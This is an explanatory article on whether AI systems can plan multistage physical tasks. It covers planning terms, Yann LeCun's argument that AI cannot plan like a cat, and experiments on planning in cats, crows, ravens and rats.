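# Can AI systems plan multistage physical tasks?

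## What a multistage physical plan involves

A multistage physical task, such as tidying a kitchen or changing a tyre, takes several steps, and later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. People do such tasks with little thought, but engineers have struggled for decades to build robots that can do them. Researchers disagree about how well current AI systems can plan them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that AI lacks a planning ability that cats and rats have. Others reply that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, will write a sensible physical plan on request. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "plan" means.

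The following example introduces the terms. A person in an armchair asks a household robot to fetch some medicine from the kitchen and throw away a spoiled carton of milk on the way. The medicine is in a closed drawer and the carton is on the counter. The robot has one arm and can hold only one thing at a time.

### States, actions and goals

A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment. Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, a survey of planning methods for robots, build a state out of variables, each with a short list of possible values. Five variables will do for the errand:

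- the robot is at the armchair, the counter, the bin or the drawer;
- its hand is empty, holds the medicine or holds the carton;
- the drawer is open or closed;
- the medicine is in the drawer, in the hand or with the person;
- the carton is on the counter, in the hand or in the bin.

That makes 15 values and 216 combinations, though some are impossible, such as the hand being empty while holding the carton. A second carton would at least triple the number. The count grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a planner for a real kitchen cannot list every state and look up what to do.

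A *goal* is a partial description of a state. Here, the goal is that the medicine is with the person and the carton is in the bin. Anything the goal leaves out can end up any way, so a robot that left the drawer open would still succeed. The goal also leaves out the words "on the way", so a robot that delivered the medicine first and came back for the carton would still meet it. Anyone who cares about the order has to state that separately.

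An *action* changes the state. Its *precondition* is what must be true before the robot can do it, and its *effect* is what it changes.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a place | Robot is somewhere else | Robot is at that place |
| Pick up carton | Robot at counter, carton there, hand empty | Hand holds carton |
| Drop carton in bin | Robot at bin, hand holds carton | Carton in bin, hand empty |
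| Open drawer | Robot at drawer, drawer closed, hand empty | Drawer open |
| Take medicine | Robot at drawer, drawer open, medicine inside, hand empty | Hand holds medicine |
| Hand over medicine | Robot at armchair, hand holds medicine | Medicine with person, hand empty |

A *plan* in this sense is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when that action begins and the final state meets the goal. For example, this plan has nine actions: go to the counter, pick up the carton, go to the bin, drop the carton, go to the drawer, open it, take the medicine, go to the armchair, hand the medicine over.

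The preconditions rule out some ways of reordering the plan. If the robot walks from the counter straight to the drawer, it is still holding the carton and cannot open anything. If it takes the medicine first and then stops at the counter, it cannot pick up the carton without putting the medicine down, and the table has no action for that. Other changes are harmless. The robot could open the drawer first, deal with the carton and then come back, though this adds a trip. The constraints also depend on the robot's body. A robot with two arms could hold the carton in one hand and pull the drawer open with the other, so a plan that fails for one robot may work for another.

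### The levels of a plan

The table leaves out nearly everything that makes the errand physically hard. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2024) explains why planners use so little detail. Someone planning to take a book from a shelf considers which shelf it is on, whether it is within reach and whether a hand is free. They don't need to consider the gap for their fingers until they reach for the book. The textbook therefore separates descriptive models, which give an action's preconditions and effects, from operational models, which specify how to perform it.

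In practice there are more than two levels. The errand's goal is at the top, and below it are subgoals, such as "the carton is in the bin" and "the drawer is open". The next level down consists of skills, the named actions a robot has ready to use. A *skill library* is a fixed set of skills that a planner can call. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot that did a similar errand in a real kitchen had skills for navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking from a drawer.

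The step "open drawer" breaks down into a series of hand positions for reaching the handle, closing the fingers and pulling back. Garrett and colleagues point out that a gripper can move freely in space, but once it has a firm hold on a drawer handle it can travel only along a single line, which depends on where it grips the handle. The lowest level of the plan consists of joint commands. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) defines a robot's *configuration* as the set of numbers that fixes its shape and place, such as the angle of each joint and the position of its wheeled base. The motors need new targets for those numbers many times a second.

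Nau (2025), in *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, breaks another errand into small actions. "Bring o7 to room2" (o7 is an object) splits into fetching and delivering, which split into trips between rooms, and a trip includes "open door". To open the door, the robot must identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it, pull, and move back. The robot may not be able to tell what kind of door it faces until it gets there, so it cannot plan all of this in advance. Planning the broad steps first and adding detail to each as needed is called *hierarchical planning*.

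The upper levels of a plan can't ignore the lower ones. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a stove burner. "Pick up the pot, put it on the burner" looks complete until the planner checks the geometry and finds a kettle on that burner. No choice of grip or arm movement will solve this, so the planner has to add a top-level step to move the kettle. In the errand, a bin in front of the drawer would have the same effect. Even a choice that looks minor can block a later step, since the way a robot grips an object may make it impossible to set the object down where it has to go.

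A claim that AI "can plan" or "cannot plan" a physical task means little unless it specifies the level of planning. A chatbot that writes "open the drawer and take out the medicine" has planned at the level of skills and left everything below that level to whoever carries out the instruction. A robot arm that pulls drawers open smoothly after practising on thousands of them may have nothing in its software about why someone wants a particular drawer open. Fetching the medicine requires both choosing the steps and carrying out the movements, and a system can be good at one of these but very bad at the other.

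### Carrying a plan out

Ghallab and colleagues list the assumptions behind the simplest planning methods: nothing changes unless the robot acts, every action has exactly its predicted effect, and the robot always has a complete and correct record of the state. If a kitchen met these assumptions, which none does, the robot could carry out its nine actions without checking the results. This is called working in *open loop*. In *closed loop*, the robot checks after each step and adjusts.

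Suppose the robot's fingers close beside the medicine bottle and miss it. In open loop, the robot goes to the armchair anyway and holds out an empty hand. In the textbook's slightly better procedure, the robot observes the state before each action and stops if a precondition does not hold. But the action after taking the medicine is "go to the armchair", whose only precondition is that the robot be somewhere else, so the robot still makes the trip. It detects the problem only when it is about to hand over the bottle, and then it gives up. To catch the miss at the drawer, the robot has to check that the last action had its intended effect, and to recover, it needs a way to try again or make a new plan.

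A common compromise is to plan part of the way, carry out a step or two, then look again and replan. This copes well with surprises, but Ghallab and colleagues warn that it can lead a robot into a situation from which it can no longer reach the goal. Looking again and correcting works for mistakes the robot can undo, but is of little use after it has dropped and smashed a bottle.

### Where an attempt can go wrong

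An *episode* is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and it can fail even when the planning is correct. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning failures, where the robot pursues the wrong target or subgoal or takes them in the wrong order, from execution failures, where it pursues the right subgoal but doesn't achieve it. For example, heading for the drawer with the carton still in hand is a planning failure, while dropping the medicine is an execution failure. *Guardian* (2025) makes the same distinction but also counts plans whose steps contradict one another as planning failures.

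Failures of sight need their own category, because they can ruin a plan that contains no mistake in reasoning. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system that does not recognise a fork from a distance because it blends into the tabletop, so the fork is missing from the starting state and from every plan based on it. A white packet of medicine on a white drawer lining could cause the same problem. Memory can fail in a similar way. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) counts cases in which the robot had found an object earlier but stored or retrieved the wrong location for it.

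A related problem is *grounding*, which means matching the words of a plan to objects, places and possible actions in a particular scene. In a kitchen with six drawers, the system must identify which one "the drawer" refers to, and it must distinguish "the spoiled carton" from the fresh one next to it.

These categories are harder to separate in practice. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a missed grasp. The robot may have had an out-of-date estimate of the object's position, chosen an unsuitable grip, or moved too late, and an observer could not tell which from the miss alone.

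Researchers also classify failures differently. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a robot that reaches for a basket when it should pick up a cloth, which they class as a planning failure because the robot chose the wrong target. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) counts grasping a neighbouring object as an execution failure, along with slips and drops. An observer could find the two events hard to tell apart. The share of failures attributed to planning is therefore not directly comparable between studies.

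It can be easier to agree on where an attempt failed than on why. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a task into stages, each a change in the world that the task requires. For example, a robot that has to store a tomato in a fridge must get the door open, then get the tomato in, then get the door shut, which makes three stages. If something irreversible happens, such as the robot falling over, they assign the failure to the stage where it happened. Otherwise, they assign it to the stage of the earliest mistake that the robot did not correct.

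### The kinds of AI system

Several kinds of system come into the argument, and they do different parts of the errand.

A *language model* is a neural network trained mainly to predict text. It can answer questions, reason and write code, but it must work from a written description of the kitchen. A *vision-language model* also takes images as input, so it can look for the carton in a photograph of the counter.

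A *vision-language-action model* is a vision-language model trained further on robot data to output movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes RT-2, the 2023 Google model that gave the type its name. RT-2 received an instruction and a camera image and output a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opened. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one simple task. Current models usually output a short sequence of future movements at once, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). In some designs, one model outputs the next subtask in words and another turns those words into movements.

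A *world model* predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. The table of preconditions and effects above is a tiny world model written by hand. Learned world models often predict images. Given a view of a closed drawer and a pulling movement, such a model would generate a view of the open drawer. Nau describes planning as prediction plus search, so a planning system must also compare possible actions and choose among them.

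A *coding agent* is a language model in a software setup, often called a harness, that lets it write and run code, look at the results and continue. On a robot, as *HexaShell* (2026) describes it, the model receives a task and camera images, writes a program that uses the robot's controls, runs it and observes what happened. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) contrasts this with earlier work, in which a language model wrote the robot's program but could not debug it. Coding agents are hard to place on a single level. Wang and colleagues, for example, let theirs choose between issuing movements directly, writing a program that issues them, and training a separate neural network to do the moving.

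### What the dispute turns on

Much of the argument about AI and physical planning is over which of these abilities to count. People disagree about whether a correct list of steps is a plan if the system that wrote it has never seen the kitchen. They also disagree about whether a system must predict what an action will do before taking it, or whether it is enough to act, look and correct, given that some mistakes break things. If engineers built the skill "open drawer" in advance, it is unclear how much credit for the errand should go to the model that called it. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the kitchen has to be before success is evidence of planning rather than practice in similar kitchens.

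## The argument that AI lacks the planning ability of a cat

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. He has a financial stake in the argument below, though he was making it well before he founded the company.

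He gave a long version of it in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. LeCun does not number his steps there, but the argument comes apart into five premises and a conclusion:

1. Animals without language plan complex actions. Cats and dogs, LeCun said, "can plan really complex actions".
2. Planning needs a model that predicts the results of actions. People plan a physical task "by essentially imagining the result".
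3. Complex action needs several levels of planning. Hierarchical planning is "absolutely necessary if you want to plan complex actions".
4. Nobody knows how to train a system to learn those levels.
5. Text carries too little information about the physical world to teach them. "There's just not enough information there."

Conclusion: a system that learns by predicting text cannot plan physical action as a cat does, and more text will not fix this.

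LeCun uses "planning" to mean the whole process, including movement. In a talk at Columbia University, he said he wanted machines to plan down to the most basic levels, as many animals can and language models cannot (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He mostly takes for granted how well cats and rats plan, which is a question for experiments on animals.

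### Bytes and brain cells

LeCun supports the premise about text with a calculation. A language model of 2024 learned from about 10¹³ tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at roughly two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data along the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes a second:

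16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

So the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data through sight as the model got from nearly all the public text on the internet.

The interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold more than a byte of vision. LeCun agreed but replied that compression makes text harder to learn from, because a system that learns by filling in gaps depends on redundancy, and video has far more of it. That is a reasonable point about learning methods, but it also means that the byte count alone is weak evidence. Children born blind receive almost none of the visual data and still learn to find a cup and fill it. A foal walks within hours of birth, with almost no experience. LeCun could answer that touch stands in for sight and that evolution did the foal's learning in advance,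 but then his argument would no longer rest on vision's 20 megabytes a second.

LeCun has also compared the sizes of cat brains and AI models. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes him as saying that a cat's brain has 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, or 1.76 trillion in total. LeCun argued that if the two are about the same size and the cat still understands the physical world better, AI is "missing something conceptually big".

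The blog post points out that a synapse, the connection between two neurons, is much more complicated than a model parameter. If that complexity matters, the models of 2024 were effectively smaller than a cat's brain, and they may have lacked size more than any new concept. One commenter countered that a cat's brain also has to keep a heart beating and coordinate four legs, which a language model doesn't have to do. Neither side has a way to convert synapses into parameters, so the comparison is more useful for prompting discussion than as evidence.

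### From New York to Paris

LeCun's usual example of hierarchical planning is a trip to Paris from his office at New York University. He treats each goal as a distance to reduce and breaks it into smaller goals until he reaches muscle movements. Each row of the table expands the first step of the row above.

| Goal | Steps |
|---|---|
| Be in Paris | Go to the airport, catch a plane |
| Be at the airport | Go down to the street, hail a taxi |
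| Be in the street | Go to the lift, ride down, walk out |
| Be at the lift | Stand up, open the office door, walk over, press the button |
| Be standing | Send commands to the muscles, millisecond by millisecond |

LeCun gives two reasons not to plan the whole trip in terms of muscles, and the first is the amount of computation required. Suppose the trip takes ten hours, or 36 million milliseconds, and the traveller has a single muscle that can only be on or off in each millisecond. There would be 2 to the power of 36 million possible sequences of commands, a number with more than ten million digits. A planner would not have to try them all, since engineers have methods that start from a rough sequence and improve it, so a fast enough computer might manage the computation.

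The second reason is that the traveller lacks the information, a problem no computer could solve. The right movements for getting into the taxi depend on where it stops, how high the seat is and whether the door sticks, which nobody can know from an office upstairs.

The upper rows of the table avoid this problem because they leave out so much detail. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a layered model in which the lower levels would make detailed predictions over a short time and the higher levels would drop detail to predict further ahead. A traveller can be fairly confident that the evening flight will land in Paris the next morning without being able to predict the position of their left knee at a given moment. They can therefore settle the top rows early and leave the bottom ones for later.

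Engineers can write such levels by hand, for example as a skill library. LeCun says nobody knows how to make a machine learn them, so that it works out for itself that it should keep track of being "at the airport" and ignore the colour of the taxi. His own design for a world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a simplified summary of a scene instead of every pixel. When Fridman asked whether hierarchical planning might emerge from JEPA, LeCun answered that such planning would need an architecture built for the purpose.

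Fridman also suggested that a language model could list ten steps for the trip, then ten steps for each of those, and so on. LeCun accepted that a language model could produce such a plan as far down as words can describe the steps, provided it had trained on similar plans. He added that most people learn their high-level plans from others too, and that someone who had never heard of aeroplanes probably couldn't work out how to get to Paris. He also agreed that a language model might handle the upper levels while something like JEPA handled the lower ones. He still denies that a language model can plan the steps at the bottom of the table, or plan for a situation unlike any in its training.

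### Moravec's paradox and the embodied Turing test

LeCun often contrasts tasks that are easy for machines with tasks that are hard for them. In the 2024 interview he noted that language models could pass the bar exam, yet no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or clear the table and load the dishwasher like a ten-year-old. This pattern is called *Moravec's paradox*, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was easier to get a computer to match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because evolution had refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was so recent that people were still bad at it and so overrated its difficulty.

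Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to infer an AI system's physical ability from its exam results. LeCun made the same point more bluntly in an April 2026 lecture, arguing that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). But the paradox describes which abilities engineers managed to build first, and gives no reason to think the others will stay hard to build.

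The examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. Homes may lack robot servants because robot hands are weak, motors are expensive or manufacturers fear accidents, none of which is a failure of planning. A robot that can't load a dishwasher is behind a ten-year-old, but it could still be ahead of a cat, since cats can't load one either.

A fairer comparison would test the machine on the animal's own tasks. *Catalyzing Next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador et al., 2023), a paper by neuroscientists and AI researchers including LeCun, proposes an *embodied Turing test* that does this. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to match its living counterpart's skill at sensing and acting in the physical world. For example, an artificial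 beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump between trees.

This test would let researchers check whether AI is "worse than a cat," but it would not measure planning separately from other abilities. An artificial squirrel with poor legs would fail even if it planned its jumps well. An artificial beaver that built dams by rote would pass without the prediction that LeCun says real planning requires.

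### The claim in 2026

In the *Daedalus* conversation, LeCun said that nonhuman animals are "really smart" and that current AI systems "don't come close to that" in understanding the physical world or in planning. Two years earlier he had said that language models "certainly can't plan". By 2026 his complaint was more precise. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he told Manyika. *Search* here means generating possible solutions, checking them and keeping the best. He acknowledged that some newer systems produce many candidate answers and use a second neural network to choose among them, but he called this a "very primitive" kind of search and said that such systems are no longer pure language models. He thinks the search should run over an abstract representation of the situation, not words.

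He also explained that a mental model of the world lets a person plan in situations they have never faced. He argued that a language model instead needs training for every situation it may meet, and that training will always miss a long tail of them.

His remarks to general audiences have been blunter. "We can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence," he said at a summit covered in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. In June 2026, he told BBC News at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that even the most advanced AI understands the physical world less well than a laboratory rat, according to Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026). He compared AI with a cat again in July, at another Paris event. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he cited as proof the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive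 themselves anywhere in any conditions.

Then, in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that turned out to be able to control robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, which it did well after five iterations.

LeCun maintained his position at an event in Seoul on 12 October. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports him saying that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old does without training. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he also said language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions, which is a weaker claim than saying they can't. In a Korean-language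 report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun made a further exception for mathematics and software, saying that in other areas current AI replays knowledge that people have already built up. He added that future robots must be able to do things nobody trained them to do.

### Whether the conclusion follows

If cats plan without language, then planning does not require language, but this does not show that a system which starts from language can never learn to plan. Similarly, the fact that birds fly without engines does not show that machines with engines can't fly. LeCun needs his other premises to reach his conclusion about language models, and each is weaker than it first looks.

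One premise of the argument is that nobody knows how to train a system to learn levels of planning. In March 2024 this applied to every AI system, including JEPA, so it was no reason to single out language models. The premise also describes only what researchers knew at the time, and neural networks have gained abilities before anyone could explain how to produce them. LeCun told Manyika that he was surprised by how well simple prediction worked for text.

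The premise about text applies only to systems that learn from text alone, and the leading language models now take images as well. LeCun anticipated this objection in 2024, when he called the visual additions to language models "hacks" and said that using language to compensate for weak vision was "cheating". His reason was that those systems did not train on video and did not understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment". That leaves open what would happen if a later model did train on video.

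The premise that planning needs prediction can be read in two ways. LeCun may mean that planning consists of predicting results and searching among them. In that case, a system that reaches the goal another way has not planned, and the claim that AI cannot plan is about mechanism, so no number of successful robot episodes could refute it. He may instead mean that nothing can complete complex physical tasks without predicting results. Researchers can test that claim, but it is doubtful for the actions at the bottom of the Paris table. Most people stand up from a chair out of habit, and a robot can learn a movement by practice without working out its consequences each time.

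Another question is whether language models have a predictive model at all. When Fridman suggested that a system producing one token at a time might still draw on a rich internal model of the world, LeCun replied that this assumes it has one. Recent evidence suggests that some do, at least for puzzles. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) relays an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in environments new to the player. While solving them, Astra wrote itself a compact record of the puzzle's current state and matched each operation to the exact controls. This resembles the table of preconditions and effects for the medicine errand, except that Astra worked it out for itself. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs world models, cautions that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and a kitchen is far messier than a puzzle. Still, the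 analysis makes it hard to maintain that a language model cannot build any kind of world model.

### Three versions and what they predict

LeCun's claims vary widely in strength. In 2024 he said that physical understanding was out of reach for "the type of LLMs that we are working with today", which is a claim about current models. A few minutes later he said that predicting words would "most probably" never produce a world model, which is a claim about learning from text. By May 2025, in an interview that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes, he had ruled out reaching human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs". In June 2026 he said "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. When Gamble asked him in *AI for the Real World* whether today's models would reach that level, LeCun answered "Absolutely no."

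| Version | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Current models cannot plan like a cat | The best systems of the day fail at unfamiliar physical tasks that need several steps | A current system that does such tasks reliably |
| Text alone cannot teach it | More text brings little improvement at physical tasks, and the gains come from images, video or robot data | Physical skill that keeps rising with text training alone |
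| No language model could do it | Language models fall short even with cameras, tools and code, and success needs a separately trained world model | A language model with a camera and code that completes unfamiliar tasks without such a world model |

The claim about current models needs to be tested again with each new generation. In 2024, LeCun was talking about systems like GPT-4 and Llama 2, and he may well have been right about them. In Seoul, he repeated the claim about the models of October 2026, so it should now be tested on those.

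The claim about text is difficult to test because the strongest models no longer learn from text alone. A study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October 2026 is indirectly relevant. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they report that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If so, size is a poor substitute for the right training. A better picture of the world should help a planner, though it must still choose what to do.

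The claim about all language models is the strongest, and some of LeCun's statements of it now look wrong. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as saying in July 2026 that for real signals, such as video or industrial sensors, "LLMs are completely useless, essentially". Two months later Astra was painting bridges from a reference image, which falls well short of tidying a kitchen but is still far from useless. His statements about human-level intelligence are harder to refute, because a language model could match a cat at every physical task and still fall short of a person.

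LeCun's argument also depends heavily on what counts as a language model. He does not consider a system that generates several answers and picks one to be a pure language model. By that definition, a coding agent is even less pure, so its successes would not count against his claim. But if his claim covers only pure language models, it does not apply to the systems that people are now connecting to robots.

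## What animals have been shown to plan, and how AI does on animal tests

LeCun's argument starts from the premise that animals without language, such as cats, plan complex actions. Experiments support this much better for crows and ravens than for cats. Researchers disagree about whether even these birds think ahead or repeat what they learned in training, and people disagree about language models in much the same way.

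### Cats

A common test of whether an animal understands cause and effect is to put food out of reach with a string attached. In 2009, researchers tried this on fifteen domestic cats. All could pull a single string to get a treat. With two parallel strings, only one of which was attached to a treat, no cat consistently chose the right one. When the strings crossed, one cat consistently chose the wrong string and the others did no better than chance.

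Even pulling the single string may not require understanding. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks* (2024) explains that an animal can succeed by going for the nearest reward, or by pulling at random and continuing because the food is getting closer. That would be closed-loop control without a plan.

Cats don't do much better at finding hidden objects. Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025), in *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*, tested 18 cats in their own homes. A person hid a toy in one of two cardboard boxes while the cat watched, and 56% of the cats did not find it. Cats have passed similar tests in other studies, so some of these may not have wanted the toy. However, Saho Takagi of Kyoto University found that cats use sounds to predict the appearance of objects they cannot see, according to Gizmodo's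 *Your Cat Can Grasp Some Basic Laws of Physics*.

None of these tests requires a multistage plan, so a cat could fail them all and still be able to plan a hunt. But the tests give little support to LeCun's claim about cats.

### Tools for a later step

New Caledonian crows use sticks as tools in the wild. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues gave seven captive crows tasks that needed up to three tools in sequence. They noted that several mental processes could produce such behaviour. For example, a crow that can see the whole problem might react to one thing at a time instead of planning the sequence.

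In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) used a wooden screen to stop crows from seeing more than one stage of a problem at a time. The crow started with a short stick. One side of the screen hid a tube containing a stone, another hid a tube containing a longer stick, and a third hid meat on a platform that collapsed when a stone fell on it. The crow had to use the short stick to get the stone, ignore the longer stick, and take the stone to the meat. In a mirror-image version, the crow started with a stone and needed the longer stick.

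Of 14 crows, 11 eventually reached the pass mark of 16 correct choices out of 20 when they started with the stick, but only four did when they started with the stone. Four of eight crows then passed a test with a mixture of problems, including one where they could take a stone straight to the food and should ignore the other tools.

The last experiment changed what the crows had to remember. Both hidden devices now contained the same kind of tool, but the crow could operate only one of them with what it was holding. All three crows tested passed within their first 20 attempts when they started with a stick. When they started with a stone, only one passed within 60 attempts, and it needed more than 20.

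In a 2018 experiment with eight crows, Gruber and colleagues counted it as an error if a crow picked up its tool and then inspected the devices, so the crow had to decide where to go before it picked anything up. The experiment is good evidence that some crows can keep hidden objects in mind and choose an action for the sake of a later one. But the crows needed a lot of practice. In one training stage alone, they made an average of about 31 errors before they learned to choose between tools in different compartments.

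Ravens had to remember for much longer in Kabadayi and Osvath's *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017). Five ravens took part, four in each of two tasks. In one, they learned that a stone would open a box of food, and in the other, they learned to trade a token with a person for food. Later, in a different place with no box or trader in sight, they could take one item from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. In some tests, the tray also held a small treat they could eat immediately. The table shows how often they took the useful object.

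| When they could use it | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| After 15 minutes | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| After 17 hours | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| After 15 minutes, with a treat on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Immediately, with a treat on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

A raven picking at random would choose correctly one time in four, or one time in five when the treat was on the tray. The ravens chose correctly in all eight of their first trials, before they could have learned from the test. One raven worked out how to open the box without the stone, so it had to be left out of the remaining stone tests.

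### Planning or association

Critics proposed a simpler explanation, *associative learning*, in which an animal links an action or object with the reward that follows. The ravens had learned in training that the stone and the token led to food, so they may have taken these objects because they had come to value them, without planning for the next day. If so, their perfect first trials are not surprising.

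Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, cites Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf among these critics, and tested the explanation by simulating the experiment. Lind's simulated raven stores one value for each object or situation and another for each action it could take there. The value of an object, *w*, changes after each step by

Δ*w* = α(*u* + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u* is the inborn value of whatever comes next (6 for the good food, 0 for a person), *w*′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning, which Lind set at 0.2. The values of actions change by the same rule.

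This example assumes that the token and the trader both start with a value of zero, and it leaves out the model's small penalty for each action. In each round of training, the raven takes the token, meets the trader and gets the food.

| Rounds of training | Value of the trader | Value of the token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5.36 | 3.75 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

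The value of the food spreads back to the trader and then to the token. After 35 rounds of token training, the number the real ravens had, the token in this example is worth almost as much as the food. A simulated raven will therefore take the token with no trader in sight, and will usually pass up a treat worth 2, even though it cannot represent tomorrow or imagine making the trade. Lind also ran a version without the learned values of objects, which failed because taking a token never produces food immediately.

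The full model reproduced the main pattern of the raven results, and of an earlier experiment in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools for up to 14 hours. But when the real ravens had to wait and there was a treat on the tray, they took the treat in about a quarter of the token trials, while the model predicted that they would almost never do so. Lind concludes that associative learning could account for the results, which leaves open whether ravens actually rely on it.

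Lind also argues that researchers should not dismiss association as too simple, because associative learning models in AI have beaten people at Go and chess. But the Go program Lind cites also searched through possible future moves, which Lind's model cannot do, so the program's wins are weak evidence for what association can do alone.

The two sides disagree partly about what "planning" means. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) defines it as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind quotes this definition and replies that the simulated raven meets it. The simulated raven does not meet LeCun's definition, which requires imagining the result.

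The crow experiments face a similar objection. Vonk (2019), in *Sticks and stones*, argues that the crows had already learned that sticks work in tubes and stones work on platforms, so they could solve each problem by following the strongest link to a past reward. Vonk adds that many crows failed, which suggests that the task may involve more than simple association.

Vonk would find it more interesting to know whether animals work to get a particular tool only when it will be useful. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020) reports a test of this. Taylor and Suddendorf, two critics of the raven study, co-wrote it. The crows watched someone set up one of several devices and later had to choose a tool for it. Three of four crows changed their choice to suit the device they had seen. A general liking for one tool can't explain that, although a crow could still have learned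 separately which tool goes with each device. The sample was also small, because five of the nine crows didn't complete the initial training.

*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) describes "abundant disagreements" in the wider literature about how to interpret such experiments, and other researchers have failed to replicate some of their results. Scrub jays store food in places where they have learned to expect no breakfast, but Canada jays do not.

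### Rats

Researchers have also looked for planning in the brains of rats, the other animal that LeCun often mentions. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can tell which location they represent, even when the rat is somewhere else. *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) found that before a rat crossed an open arena to a remembered goal, its place cells fired in brief sequences that tended to trace a path there.

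This activity is the closest thing in these experiments to an animal "imagining the result". The same kind of activity also appears during rest and sleep, when it often retraces where the rat has been. In a later review, *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, Pfeiffer (2018) notes that the sequences may guide the animal's next action or may be an incidental product of how the cells are connected.

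Later evidence is mixed. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) reports that in a maze where some arms gave electric shocks, nearly all the sequences occurred where the rats collected food, and the sequences favoured neither the safe arms nor the dangerous ones. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals could take new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus, so they cannot need these sequences for every new route. However, *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (2026) reports that rapid sweeps of hippocampal activity point towards the goal while rats are moving.

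*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) describes a neural network that can stop and simulate a route before it moves, and compares the simulated routes with hippocampal replay sequences in rats. The two are similar, partly because the researchers allowed the network to simulate routes only while it was standing still.

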